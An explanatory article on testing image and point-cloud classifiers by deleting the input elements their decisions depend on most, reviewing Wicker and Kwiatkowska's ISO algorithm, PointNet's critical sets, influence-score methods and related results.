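# Testing a model's robustness by deleting the inputs its decision depends on most

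## Deleting parts of an input instead of perturbing all of it

A deletion test measures how robust a machine-learning model is by removing parts of an input, such as points from a laser scan, patches from a photograph or words from a sentence, and recording how the model's decision changes. A model is robust in this sense if its decisions stay the same when the input loses parts the model should not need. Deletion tests belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs altered to make a model fail. Most work in that field instead changes nearly every part of the input, each by an amount too small for a person to notice.

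### Models, elements and adversarial examples

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, describe such a model as a function whose input is a set x = {x₁, …, xₙ}. Each element xᵢ is one removable part of the input, such as a 3D point, an image patch or a word. The function returns a choice D(x), such as "car", and a confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to that choice. (They write N for the model. The letter D comes from Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), who extended the description to inputs that mix images with text in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*.) A standard neural classifier, as defined formally by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, computes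 a probability for every class and chooses the class with the highest. Its confidence can therefore fall a long way without changing its choice. For example, if a scan scores 0.95 for "car" and 0.55 after some points are deleted, the model still chooses "car".

An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that stays close to x but leads the model to a different choice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early known attacks of this kind to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004, and reports that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for linear models and neural networks. The usual formula, given in *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023), is to make ‖x′ − x‖ₚ as small as possible subject to D(x′) ≠ D(x), where D is the model's choice. The double bars stand for the distance between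 the two inputs, and the choice of p, which sets how that distance is measured, matters a great deal.

### Three ways of measuring a change

An input might consist of the brightnesses of five pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6). Carlini and Wagner list three widely used distances between an original input and a changed one. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any one element. The l₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l₀ distance is the number of elements that changed, regardless of how much.

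| Change | Result | l∞ | l₂ | l₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every element by 0.05 | (0.85, 0.25, 0.65, 0.45, 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 5 |
| Delete the third element | (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Turn the second element white | (0.9, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

(Deletion here means writing a zero, since an image cannot have a hole in it. A model that takes a set of points would simply receive four points where it had five.)

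The deletion in the second row is fourteen times as large as the change in the first by the l∞ measure, but a fifth of the size by the l₀ measure. An attacker who has to keep l∞ small has no reason to leave any element alone, because once one element has changed by 0.05, changing the other four by 0.05 doesn't increase the distance. An attacker who has to keep l₂ small also gains from spreading the change across elements, though less so. Changing one element by 0.1 and changing four elements by 0.05 each both give an l₂ distance of 0.1, but if the elements carry equal weight in the model's score, the four small changes shift that score twice as far.

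Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much an attacker gains by spreading a change across every element of an input. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n elements and the weights have average size m. If every element moves by ε in the harmful direction, the score shifts by εmn, while the l∞ distance stays at ε however many elements there are. With ε at 0.007 and m at 0.1, the score shifts by 0.0035 for five elements and by 105 for a colour photograph made up of 150,000 numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work. In their test, a change of 0.007 per value altered the class that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

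Vishwamitra and colleagues compared the two styles of attack on Pythia, a model that answers questions about pictures, using 100 pictures. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated small steps towards a wrong answer, fooled the model nearly every time and altered on average 96.47% of the elements of each image. The researchers then covered by hand the parts of each image that they judged the model to be matching with the question. This fooled the model in half the cases and altered 7.25% of the elements. They concluded that attacks of the first type fail to identify the best elements to change. The results do not quite support this, because the success rates differ and projected gradient descent was not designed to limit how many elements it changed. They do show that the two methods changed very different shares of the image.

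Deletions are measured by counting elements, as l₀ changes are, but they are more restricted. Wicker and Kwiatkowska point out that an l₀ attack may hide parts of an object, add spurious parts or move a few. A deletion test can only remove elements, because x′ must be a subset of x. The change in the third row of the table affects a single element, but it isn't a deletion because it adds a bright spot.

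### The smallest deletion that changes the decision

With that restriction, the general formula becomes the central problem of the subject. Wicker and Kwiatkowska state it as finding, among all x′ contained in x for which D(x′) ≠ D(x), the one that minimizes |x| − |x′|, where the bars now count elements. The goal is to change the model's decision by deleting as few elements as possible. The elements deleted in the solution form the minimum deletion set. Its size is a robustness score for one model on one input, and a larger set means a more robust decision.

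A toy model could add up the five brightnesses and answer "bright" if the total is above 1.4 and "dark" otherwise. The example input totals 2.8, so the answer is "bright". Deleting any single pixel leaves at least 1.9, so the answer stays the same. Deleting the pixels worth 0.9 and 0.7 leaves 1.2, which changes the answer to "dark". The minimum deletion set therefore has two elements, though it is not unique, since deleting the pixels worth 0.9 and 0.6 also works. The condition compares the model's new choice with its old one, not with the correct answer, so a deletion may well correct a wrong choice.

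Checking every case is easy for five pixels. A set of n elements has 2ⁿ subsets, and excluding x itself leaves 2ⁿ − 1 candidates for x′, which is 31 here. Twenty elements give about a million candidates, and a scan of 2,048 points, the size Wicker and Kwiatkowska used, gives a 617-digit number of them. Fixing the size of the deletion in advance does not help much. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) estimates that checking every way to remove 10 items from 100 would take roughly 200 days at a microsecond each, and that removing 11 would take four and a half years.

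The items Konrad and Kuschnig consider are training examples. Statisticians call a set of them "influential" if leaving it out changes an estimate. For example, *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) raises the possibility that two small island nations account for a striking result about rugged terrain and economic development in Africa. A deletion test instead removes parts of the single input the model is about to make a decision on, leaving the training data and the trained model unchanged.

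### Targeted deletion, random deletion and the deletion curve

Because testers can't try every subset, they usually estimate how much the decision depends on each element, called its influence score, and remove elements in order from the highest score down. This method is called targeted deletion, though elsewhere in the adversarial literature a "targeted" attack is one that aims at a particular wrong class. Random deletion serves as the baseline.

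Either method produces a deletion curve, which plots the model's accuracy on a set of test inputs against the share of elements removed. If the tester removes the brightest pixels from the toy model's input first, the answer "bright" survives one deletion and changes at the second, with 40% of the input gone. Averaged over all random orders, "bright" always survives the first deletion, survives the second in 80% of cases and the third in 20%, and never survives the fourth. Random deletion alone would therefore make this model look much more robust than it is in the worst case. The gap can also be large on real models. Wicker and Kwiatkowska deleted a quarter of the points from one point-cloud classifier's inputs and measured 79.4% accuracy under random deletion and 17.9% under targeted deletion.

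Deletion curves were first used to evaluate explanations of models, not to test robustness. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used them to grade heatmaps, which mark the image regions that supposedly determined a classifier's choice. Regions are destroyed once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and the grade is the area between the two curves. With a good heatmap, the first curve drops at once and the second stays level almost to the end. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed and took a small area under the curve as the sign of a good explanation. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) reports that in one of the *RISE* examples, covering about 4% of the pixels changed the predicted class.

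Explanation researchers thus hold the model fixed and treat a steep drop as evidence that the ranking is good, whereas a robustness test treats it as evidence that the model is fragile. A flat curve can mean either that the model is robust or that the influence scores are poor. Random deletion helps to tell these apart, because a good ranking should cause a steeper drop than a random one. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models that predict the state of the Earth system, also removes inputs in order of magnitude, to check whether high influence scores merely reflect large values. Removing the top-scored input fields changed the predictions more than removing the largest ones, which suggests that the scores reflect more than magnitude.

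How good the scores can be depends partly on how much access the tester has to the model. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's weights and internal values. (NIST's stricter definition also includes knowledge of the training data.) With black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Cases in between are called gray-box. Black-box access is enough both to delete parts of an input and to estimate the scores. Petsiuk and colleagues estimated them by sending an image classifier many randomly masked copies of a picture and noting which masks left its confidence high. But scoring this way takes many queries. Even deleting each of an input's n elements one at a time takes n queries, and testing pairs takes more.

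### Reasons to delete, and a reason not to stop there

One argument for deletion is that many inputs cannot be changed slightly. The smallest change to a word, for example, is to replace it with a different word. Wicker and Kwiatkowska make a similar case about voxel grids, which divide space into small cubes and record the probability that each is occupied. Adding a little to every cell would give the empty air around a car a small probability of being occupied, which no scanner produces. Their case is weaker for point clouds, where coordinates are continuous and an attacker can shift every point slightly. The objection that large enough shifts make the shape unrecognisable to people too does not apply to small shifts, and Li and colleagues describe attacks on point clouds that adapt the methods used for images.

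Missing data is also common, unlike finely tuned noise. A car's laser scanner records only the sides of an object that face it, its readings vary from one sweep to the next, and a parked van may hide half a pedestrian, a problem that researchers on pedestrian detection had taken up earlier. This is a good reason to test models on incomplete inputs, but a less direct reason to test them on worst-case deletions, since a van blocks one connected region and does not pick out the thirty points that matter most. The reason for testing worst-case deletions has to be caution, or the possibility that somebody will make them deliberately. NIST reports a case relevant to the second reason, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The people who made them had used no optimisation and had cropped, masked or blurred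 images. Cropping and masking are crude forms of deletion.

Robustness to small perturbations also does not show how a model will perform when parts of its input are deleted. A guarantee that the answer stays the same when each element changes by at most 0.05 does not cover the second row of the table, where one element changes by 0.7. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness within a fixed l_p distance necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and add that the field has largely failed to achieve even that.

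Robustness to small perturbations is still necessary, though, and testing for it exposes faults that deletion cannot. Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If two inputs differ by less than that at every pixel, a sensible classifier should treat them the same, and one that doesn't is clearly at fault. Carlini and Wagner showed something close to this when they made Inception v3, a large image classifier, fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Deletion rarely reveals a fault this clearly, because it removes information and the new answer may be reasonable for what is left.

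Deletion cannot find some faults. The toy model classifies the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which totals 1.3, as "dark". Raising every pixel by 0.03, a change hardly anyone would see, brings the total to 1.45 and changes the answer to "bright". Deleting pixels never raises the total, so it cannot cause this change, and a tester who only deleted pixels would record the decision as perfectly robust.

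## Why random deletion makes models look safer than they are

PointNet kept 79.4% accuracy under random deletion but only 17.9% under targeted deletion. It is a neural network that reads a point cloud directly, without first converting it to a grid or a picture. The design is old, from 2016, but it is simple enough to show which points its decisions depend on most. Its reliance on those points explains much of the gap between the two results.

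### How PointNet summarises a scan

A scanner can list the same n points in n! different orders, and a classifier should give the same answer for all of them. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) solves this with max pooling. It first applies the same small network to each point separately, turning the point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, one per channel. Each channel responds to points in some region of space. For each channel, max pooling keeps the largest value that any point reached and discards the rest. The whole scan is then summarized by 1,024 numbers, however many points it had, and a second network predicts the class from them. The full classifier is f(x) = γ(max h(xᵢ)), where h is the first network, γ is the second, and the maximum is taken separately for each channel.

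Max pooling takes the largest value in a list, which doesn't depend on the list's order, so the model's answer doesn't depend on it. Order doesn't affect an average either, but max pooling was more accurate on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories, reaching 87.1% compared with 83.8% for averaging.

A miniature version with five points and three channels shows what pooling discards:

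| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summary | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Points A, B and C each supply one of the three maxima. D and E supply none, so deleting either or both leaves the summary unchanged. The critical set consists of the points whose individual removal changes the summary, here A, B and C.

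Qi and colleagues proved that the number of channels limits how many points the summary can depend on. For each of the K channels, pick one point that reaches the maximum. This gives at most K points, since one point may supply several maxima. As long as all of them stay in the scan, the rest can go without changing the summary or the answer. (The proof covers the basic network. The full PointNet also contains two small alignment networks that pool over all the points themselves, so a deletion that affects those can change the values of every remaining point.)

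### Why its designers read this as robustness

If the answer depends only on the critical set, deleting any other points from a scan won't change it. Qi and colleagues took this as the reason PointNet tolerates missing data. Their pictures show the critical points tracing the skeleton of each object, and their experiments seemed to confirm the idea. With half of the points missing, accuracy on ModelNet40 fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they had sampled the points. In a separate comparison on scans missing half their points, PointNet's accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, while that of VoxNet, an earlier network that converts scans to voxel grids, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%.

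The proof alone doesn't explain these results. The scans had 1,024 points and the summary had 1,024 channels, so the proof allows every point to be critical. Wicker and Kwiatkowska later measured the critical sets of 1,000 test objects with 2,048 points each, and found that they typically held 450 to 500 points, roughly a quarter of the scan. With 475 critical points, deleting a random half of the scan removes around 240 of them, and the chance of sparing all 475 is less than 1 in 10¹⁴². Random deletion therefore changes the summary practically every time, but the answer usually stays the same.

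A better explanation is the continuity of h, another property that Qi and colleagues mention. Points close together on a surface receive similar values in every channel, so deleting the point that holds a maximum usually leaves a neighbour with nearly the same value. In the miniature, losing A lowers channel 1 only from 0.9 to 0.7, because C takes over. Random deletion thins the whole surface and tends to leave such substitutes in place. Targeted deletion can remove them too. If it deletes C after A, channels 1 and 3 both drop to 0.5, and D and E, which were irrelevant at the start, become critical.

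### The odds of finding the weak spot by chance

Wicker and Kwiatkowska reached the opposite conclusion from the original reading. They argued that a small critical set may offer robustness in theory but is a weakness in practice, because it gives an attacker a short list of points to try. In their opening example, PointNet classified a scan of a man in a winter coat and beanie as a plant after they removed 32 of the scan's 2,048 points. In another, a car was classified as a sofa after 26 changes.

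Suppose a model's answer changes only when 32 particular points are all deleted. A tester who tosses a coin for each point deletes all 32 with probability 2⁻³², about 1 in 4.3 billion. Deleting exactly half the points, 1,024, lowers the chance slightly, to about 1 in 5.5 billion, because each of the 32 that is deleted uses up one of the available deletions. To have an even chance of deleting all 32, the tester would have to delete about 98% of the scan, whereas an attacker who knows which 32 points matter needs to delete only 1.6%.

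This calculation assumes that only one such set exists, but there could be many, and each one raises the chance that random deletion will succeed. With M sets, the probability of deleting at least one of them completely is at most M × 2⁻³². Sets that share no points make little difference, because only 64 of them fit into 2,048 points, so the probability rises only to about 1 in 67 million. There can be far more sets if they overlap. There are nearly 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 32 points from 475, and if deleting any of those sets changed the answer, deleting a random half of all the points would succeed practically every time.

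The arithmetic allows any failure rate in the range, so only measurement can show where a real network falls. When Wicker and Kwiatkowska deleted a random half of each scan, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 82.5% to 78.2%, a net loss of about one correct answer in twenty. This rate is far higher than one in billions, so some objects must have many sets of points whose deletion causes an error, or much smaller ones. But such errors are still rare enough that a tester relying on random deletion would miss nearly all the failures that a search can find.

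Random deletion does hit critical points, but the hits are too scattered to remove a feature of the shape along with everything that could substitute for it. Wicker and Kwiatkowska point out that the chance of a random deletion hitting a critical point equals the critical set's share of the scan, which here is about one in four.

### How Iterative Salience Occlusion works

Wicker and Kwiatkowska designed the Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO) algorithm to find damaging combinations. Its inputs are a network, an object and the class the network originally assigned to that object.

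1. Compute the critical set of the scan in its current state.
2. Rank the critical points by their estimated influence.
3. Go down the ranking and delete each point if the network's confidence in the original class does not rise as a result. Stop deleting when the network chooses another class.
4. Go back through the deleted points and restore each one whose return leaves the new answer in place.
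5. Repeat with a different ranking until a stopping condition holds, such as a time limit.

The search recomputes the critical set because deletions make new points critical, as they did with D and E in the miniature. It also has a restoring step because some of its early deletions may turn out to be unnecessary.

VoxNet's convolutions blend neighbouring cells, so every point has some effect on the summary and the critical set, strictly defined, contains the whole object. Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore set a threshold and counted only the most influential 25% as critical.

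The restoring step does not guarantee the smallest possible deletion. The toy model from the previous section outputs "bright" when its five pixels, worth 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, total more than 1.4. If a poor ranking leads the algorithm to delete 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, in that order, the first three deletions leave 1.6, which is still bright, and the fourth leaves 0.9, which is dark. The algorithm can then restore the 0.2, giving 1.1, but restoring any of the other three would bring the total above 1.4. Those three pixels form an irreducible deletion set, meaning that no element can be restored without changing the output back to "bright". The minimum deletion set has only two elements, and a ranking from brightest to darkest would have found it with its first two deletions.

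### What the deletions did to two networks

Wicker and Kwiatkowska retrained PointNet and VoxNet on ModelNet40, the related ten-category dataset ModelNet10, and objects cut from the laser scans of KITTI, a self-driving dataset. On KITTI, the models had to classify each object as a car, a truck or something else. They evaluated each model on 200 sampled test objects, running ISO for 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10 and 5 seconds on ModelNet40. For the random baseline, they put each object's points in one random order and removed them in that order until the model misclassified the object.

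The table gives accuracy in per cent. In each pair, the figure for random deletion comes first and the figure for ISO second.

| Network and data | Intact | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxNet, ModelNet10 | 79.8 | 72.1 / 1.0 | 66.9 / 0 | 51.9 / 0 |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1 | 60.9 / 0 | 39.1 / 0 | 12.3 / 0 |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5 | 55.5 / 0 | 30.0 / 0 | 13.5 / 0 |
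| PointNet, ModelNet10 | 86.1 | 84.0 / 27 | 83.0 / 5 | 79.2 / 0 |
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5 | 79.4 / 17.9 | 78.2 / 4.1 | 74.3 / 0 |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0 | 72.5 / 49.5 | 72.0 / 37.5 | 68.5 / 0 |

The evidence that random deletion overstates robustness is strong. With 200 objects, sampling error could move a figure such as 17.9% by about 5 points in either direction, far less than the gap of 61.5 points. The gap appears for both networks and all three datasets. PointNet on ModelNet10 seems barely affected by losing three quarters of its input at random, yet ISO reduces its accuracy to 5% by removing half.

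Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its table supports. The abstract reports that in the worst case "these networks" fall to 0% accuracy after losing at most 6.5% of the occupied input, but that figure comes from one combination, VoxNet on ModelNet40. PointNet still had 17.9% accuracy on the same benchmark after losing 25%, and its accuracy stayed above 0% on every dataset with half removed. The text also states that every model dropped below 10% once ISO had manipulated half of the data. This holds for five of the six rows, but PointNet on KITTI kept 37.5%. KITTI has only two possible wrong answers per input, which may make errors harder to induce, though the experiment can't confirm that.

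A third claim is that random deletion overestimates robustness by around 60%. When a quarter of the input is removed, the gaps between random and targeted deletion range from 23 to 71.1 percentage points and average about 55, so the claim describes most rows fairly well but not the KITTI result for PointNet.

The comparison also gives ISO two advantages over random deletion. ISO chooses points by their influence, and it spends several seconds per object on trial and error, checking each deletion against the network's confidence. The random baseline tried only one order. Trying thousands of random orders and keeping the best would separate the effect of targeting from the effect of searching. The probability calculation suggests that this random search would still do worse than ISO on objects with only a few damaging sets, but it might match ISO on more fragile ones.

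It is less clear how much the size of the critical set explains. Wicker and Kwiatkowska suggest that a small set leads directly to ISO's success because it narrows the search. If set size were the main factor, PointNet should have been more fragile than VoxNet, because its critical sets hold about a quarter of the points while VoxNet's hold all of them. But VoxNet did worse in every row. It also did worse under random deletion, which therefore ranked the two networks correctly here even though it overstated their robustness. The two designs differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the critical set. A cleaner experiment would compare PointNets that differ only in their number of channels.

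### Two theorems and what they are worth

ISO needs the critical set, and reading it off directly requires white-box access. Wicker and Kwiatkowska present a theorem that black-box access is enough for PointNet if all the weights in the second network are non-zero. They argue that a point can be tested by deleting it and checking whether the output changes, because deleting a critical point changes the summary and therefore the output, while deleting any other point changes neither.

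The second half of the argument is right, but the first half requires more than non-zero weights. Suppose an output is twice the first channel minus the second. If deleting a point lowers the first channel by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, the output stays the same, although both weights are non-zero. Networks like PointNet also contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. A unit whose input moves from −1.3 to −1.5 outputs zero both times, so it does not pass on the change in the summary. The tester also has to see the confidences, because the chosen class will usually stay the same after a single deletion.

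Any point whose removal changes the output is critical, but the procedure misses critical points that have no visible effect when removed alone, so an attacker loses little by overlooking them at first. The KITTI experiments support this. At every level of deletion in the table, the black-box attack produced the same accuracies as the white-box one. The black-box search took longer, averaging 24.28 seconds instead of 5.06 on PointNet and 1.44 instead of 1.16 on VoxNet.

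The other theorem, on optimality, supposedly guarantees that ISO will find the smallest damaging deletion, if any exists, once it has tried every possible ranking of the critical points. Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore class ISO as a verification method, a term they use for algorithms that can prove results about a network as well as search for failures.

Trying every ranking is impractical. A critical set of 475 points has 475! orderings, a number with 1,067 digits. Testing every subset of the entire 2,048-point scan would be far quicker, because the number of subsets has only 617 digits, and it would give the same guarantee without a theorem. Even 475! underestimates the number of orderings, because the critical set changes as points are deleted.

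The guarantee as stated fails even with unlimited time, because ISO skips any deletion that raises the network's confidence. Suppose a network is 80% confident in "car", 85% confident if either of two points is deleted, and 30% confident if both are. ISO keeps whichever point is ranked first, because deleting it would raise confidence, and then keeps the other for the same reason. If deleting that pair is the only damaging deletion, no ordering will find it. The proof's remaining step, that restoring unneeded points leaves the smallest deletion for each ordering, fails for the reason the toy model showed. The exhaustive version would also have to save the best result from all its passes, which Wicker and Kwiatkowska mention only as an optional change.

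With a cutoff of a few seconds, ISO is a good heuristic search. Anyone can check a successful deletion by feeding it to the network again. If deleting a set of 32 points succeeds, the smallest set that would succeed has at most 32 points. A failed search doesn't prove that no successful deletion exists, so the ISO accuracies in the table are upper limits on the networks' accuracy under the worst possible deletions.

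### Other attacks and newer networks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, also attacked PointNet through its critical points, with milder results. They estimated how much the score for the correct class would fall if the second-largest value in each channel replaced the largest, deleted the point with the greatest estimated effect, and repeated the process. On scans of 1,024 points, their PointNet's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 78.89% after 40 deletions, 69.32% after 100 and 67.58% after 200, whereas removing up to 200 points at random did little harm.

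Losing a fifth of the scan therefore lowered accuracy by 22 points, while ISO lowered it by 65 by removing a quarter. The two teams trained their own networks on scans of different density, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The first 100 deletions lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and the next 100 lowered it by fewer than 2. ISO's results on the same kind of network make it more likely that the ranking had stopped identifying the right points than that the remaining objects were robust. ISO checks how each deletion affects the network's confidence, while Zhang and colleagues relied on an estimate of that effect.

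Later classifiers compare each point with its neighbours before pooling, or replace parts of PointNet's design. Recent attacks on them often move points instead of deleting them. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) tests attacks that can change the input only by a limited amount. Its targets are PointNet, the graph-based DGCNN, the transformer PCT and PointMamba, which is one of the newer state-space models. One reason to avoid deletion, according to *Less Is More* (2025), is that it leaves visible holes in the shape. Holes are a drawback for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, but they matter less in a safety test because real obstructions leave holes too.

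Some evidence suggests that decisions still depend heavily on a few parts of the input. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) measured this dependence with Shapley values, which average the effect of including one part over many combinations of the others. It found that networks trained in the usual way were highly sensitive to certain features. However, high sensitivity doesn't show how many points an attacker has to remove, and the most recent direct measurement looks reassuring.

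*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) deleted the 100 points with the highest influence scores from scans of 2,048 points and tested five networks, from PointNet to PointMLP (2022). Accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points on ModelNet40 and by 0.8 to 2.7 on ScanObjectNN, a set of real scanned objects with clutter and missing parts. PointNet lost 2.1 percentage points on ModelNet40, although Zhang and colleagues had lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points by deleting a slightly smaller share of a sparser scan.

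The same networks did much worse when Alonso and colleagues added 100 points in carefully chosen positions. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to 11.59%, and CurveNet's fell to 0.41%, compared with 89.3% after the deletions. Max pooling may explain why adding points can do so much more damage. Deleting a point can lower a channel only to its next-largest value, which is often still high because of a neighbouring point, but an added point can raise a channel above any value the original object produced.

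The small losses from deletion may also come from poor influence scores. In *InfoCons*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of ranking points, which helps in judging how much the choice of scores matters. For each method, they deleted 500 of the 1,024 points in ModelNet40 objects and measured how well DGCNN classified the rest. In a related experiment, their DGCNN scored 92.3% on intact objects.

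| Ranking method | Accuracy after deletion (%) | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores, calculated once | 89.87 | 0.05 |
| Gradient scores, recalculated over 20 rounds | 79.86 | 0.85 |
| InfoCons, calculated once | 73.50 | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, recalculated over 20 rounds | 63.70 | 0.29 |
| LIME3D, 100 trial deletions | 67.99 | 0.54 |
| LIME3D, 1,000 trial deletions | 45.22 | 4.54 |

Gradient scores estimate a point's influence from how the network's error changes when the point moves slightly. InfoCons trains a small extra network to pick out informative points, and LIME3D deletes many random groups of points and infers from the results which ones matter. Depending on the method, the same kind of network appears either to be barely affected by losing half its input or to fail on more than half of the objects. Recalculating the scores as points are deleted helps both methods for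 which the table gives a comparison, as expected if deletions make new points critical. Running LIME3D with ten times as many trials lowers accuracy by almost another 23 percentage points.

Alonso and colleagues also chose points by their saliency scores, so their figures may reflect the ranking as much as the five networks. The lowest accuracy in such a table is the best available estimate of worst-case robustness to deletion, but a stronger search could lower it further. Li, Zhang and colleagues caution that a ranking may lower accuracy partly because its deletions leave the object looking unlike anything the network saw in training. A steep fall in accuracy is then a poor guide to which points the original decision used.

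## Finding the parts that matter most

The result of a deletion test depends heavily on how the tester ranks the elements, as the *InfoCons* comparison showed. Better rankings usually take more computation, and every method that is practical to run misses some damaging combinations of elements.

### Four sources of influence scores

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. The tester deletes one element at a time and runs the model on all the others. An element's influence score is how much the model's loss rises when that element is deleted. The loss measures how wrong the model is, and for a classifier it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If deleting an element lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the element scores about 0.41. Scoring n elements takes n runs, plus one on the intact input.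 The tester needs only black-box access, as long as the model reports its confidences.

Using gradients takes much less computation. For each number in the input, the gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Software computes it for all the elements, however many there are, in a single backward pass from the output to the input. But the tester needs white-box access, and the gradient only estimates the effect of deleting an element, because deletion is not a slight change.

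Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have attention layers that compute weighted averages of the elements' internal values, with weights that add up to 1. The tester can read these weights off an ordinary run and rank the elements by them, but a large weight doesn't imply a large influence. Suppose three elements have values 2, 1 and 3 and weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an average of 2. If the tester deletes the first element, the other two share the weight equally and the average is still 2, so the element with the largest weight has no influence. Deleting the third element, which has a third of that weight, lowers the average to 1.75. Attention weights also have no sign, so they can't separate elements that support a decision from elements that count against it.

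None of these methods tests elements in combination. A tester can delete every pair or every triple, but the number of runs soon becomes impractical. Testers usually compromise by sampling random groups, as *RISE* and LIME3D do, and choosing how many runs to do.

| Method, for a scan of 1,024 points | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 run |
| Gradient, calculated once | 1 run and 1 backward pass |
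| Gradient, recalculated every 5 points until 200 are gone | 40 runs and 40 backward passes |
| Leave-one-out, calculated once | 1,024 runs |
| Leave-one-out, recalculated after each of 200 deletions | 184,900 runs |
| Every pair | 523,776 runs |
| Every triple | about 178 million runs |
| Every set of 200 | about 10²¹⁸ runs |

### Sliding a point towards the centre

A gradient can only be calculated for something that changes gradually, and a point is either in a scan or missing from it. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by sliding points towards the scan's centre instead of deleting them. They reasoned that a classifier recognises an object by its outer surface. All scans share the same centre after alignment, so a point there should provide almost no information about the class, and moving a point there should have nearly the same effect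 as deleting it.

The score follows in four steps.

1. Take the median of the points' x coordinates, and likewise for y and z. These three medians define the centre. (A few stray points would shift an average more than a median.)
2. Let r be a point's distance from the centre, and use the gradient to find ∂L/∂r, the rate at which the loss L changes as the point moves outwards.
3. Sliding the point inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by −(∂L/∂r)·δ. If this is positive, the model does worse as the point nears the centre.
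4. Measure position by ρ = r^(−α) instead of r, where α is a positive number that the tester chooses. By the chain rule, ∂L/∂ρ = −(1/α)·(∂L/∂r)·r^(1+α). The factor 1/α is the same for every point and doesn't affect the ranking, so Zheng and colleagues dropped it.

This leaves s = −(∂L/∂r)·r^(1+α). They set α to 1, which weights each point's slope by the square of its distance from the centre. A point 2 units from the centre with a slope of −0.3 scores 0.3 × 2² = 1.2. A point 0.5 units out with a steeper slope of −0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2.

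The extra weight for distant points is partly a choice. A linear estimate of the effect of moving a point to the centre is the slope times the distance, −(∂L/∂r)·r. Setting α to 1 multiplies this by r once more. Zheng and colleagues chose this value after experiments showed that larger ones made the deletions slightly less damaging.

A high score means that removing the point should raise the loss, so a tester looking for failures should delete the highest-scoring points first. The paper's text describes this order, but its algorithm listing reverses it. Anyone who implements the listing as printed will delete the least useful points and may conclude that the network is very robust.

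To check whether moving points to the centre can stand in for deleting them, Zheng and colleagues made thousands of pairs of scans. They deleted 100 of the 1,024 points from one scan in each pair and moved the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both scans the same class in more than 95% of pairs for each of three ways of choosing the points. This is weak evidence for randomly chosen points, because deleting 100 of them rarely changes the predicted class anyway. The check also moves points all the way to the centre, whereas the score uses only the slope at each point's starting position. A better test of the score is how much the model's performance drops when the points it ranks highest are deleted.

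### Results on three networks

Zheng and colleagues deleted the five highest-scoring points, recalculated the scores for the rest, and repeated this until they had removed 200 of the 1,024 points. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 as a percentage. PointNet++ applies PointNet repeatedly to small neighbourhoods, and DGCNN compares each point with its neighbours. The ranges in the random column cover all amounts of deletion up to 200 points.

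| Network | Random deletion | Highest scores deleted | Best result with lowest scores deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7 | 44.3 | 91.4 |
| PointNet++ | 88–90 | 58.5 | 91.1 |
| DGCNN | 89–91 | 64.2 | 91.3 |

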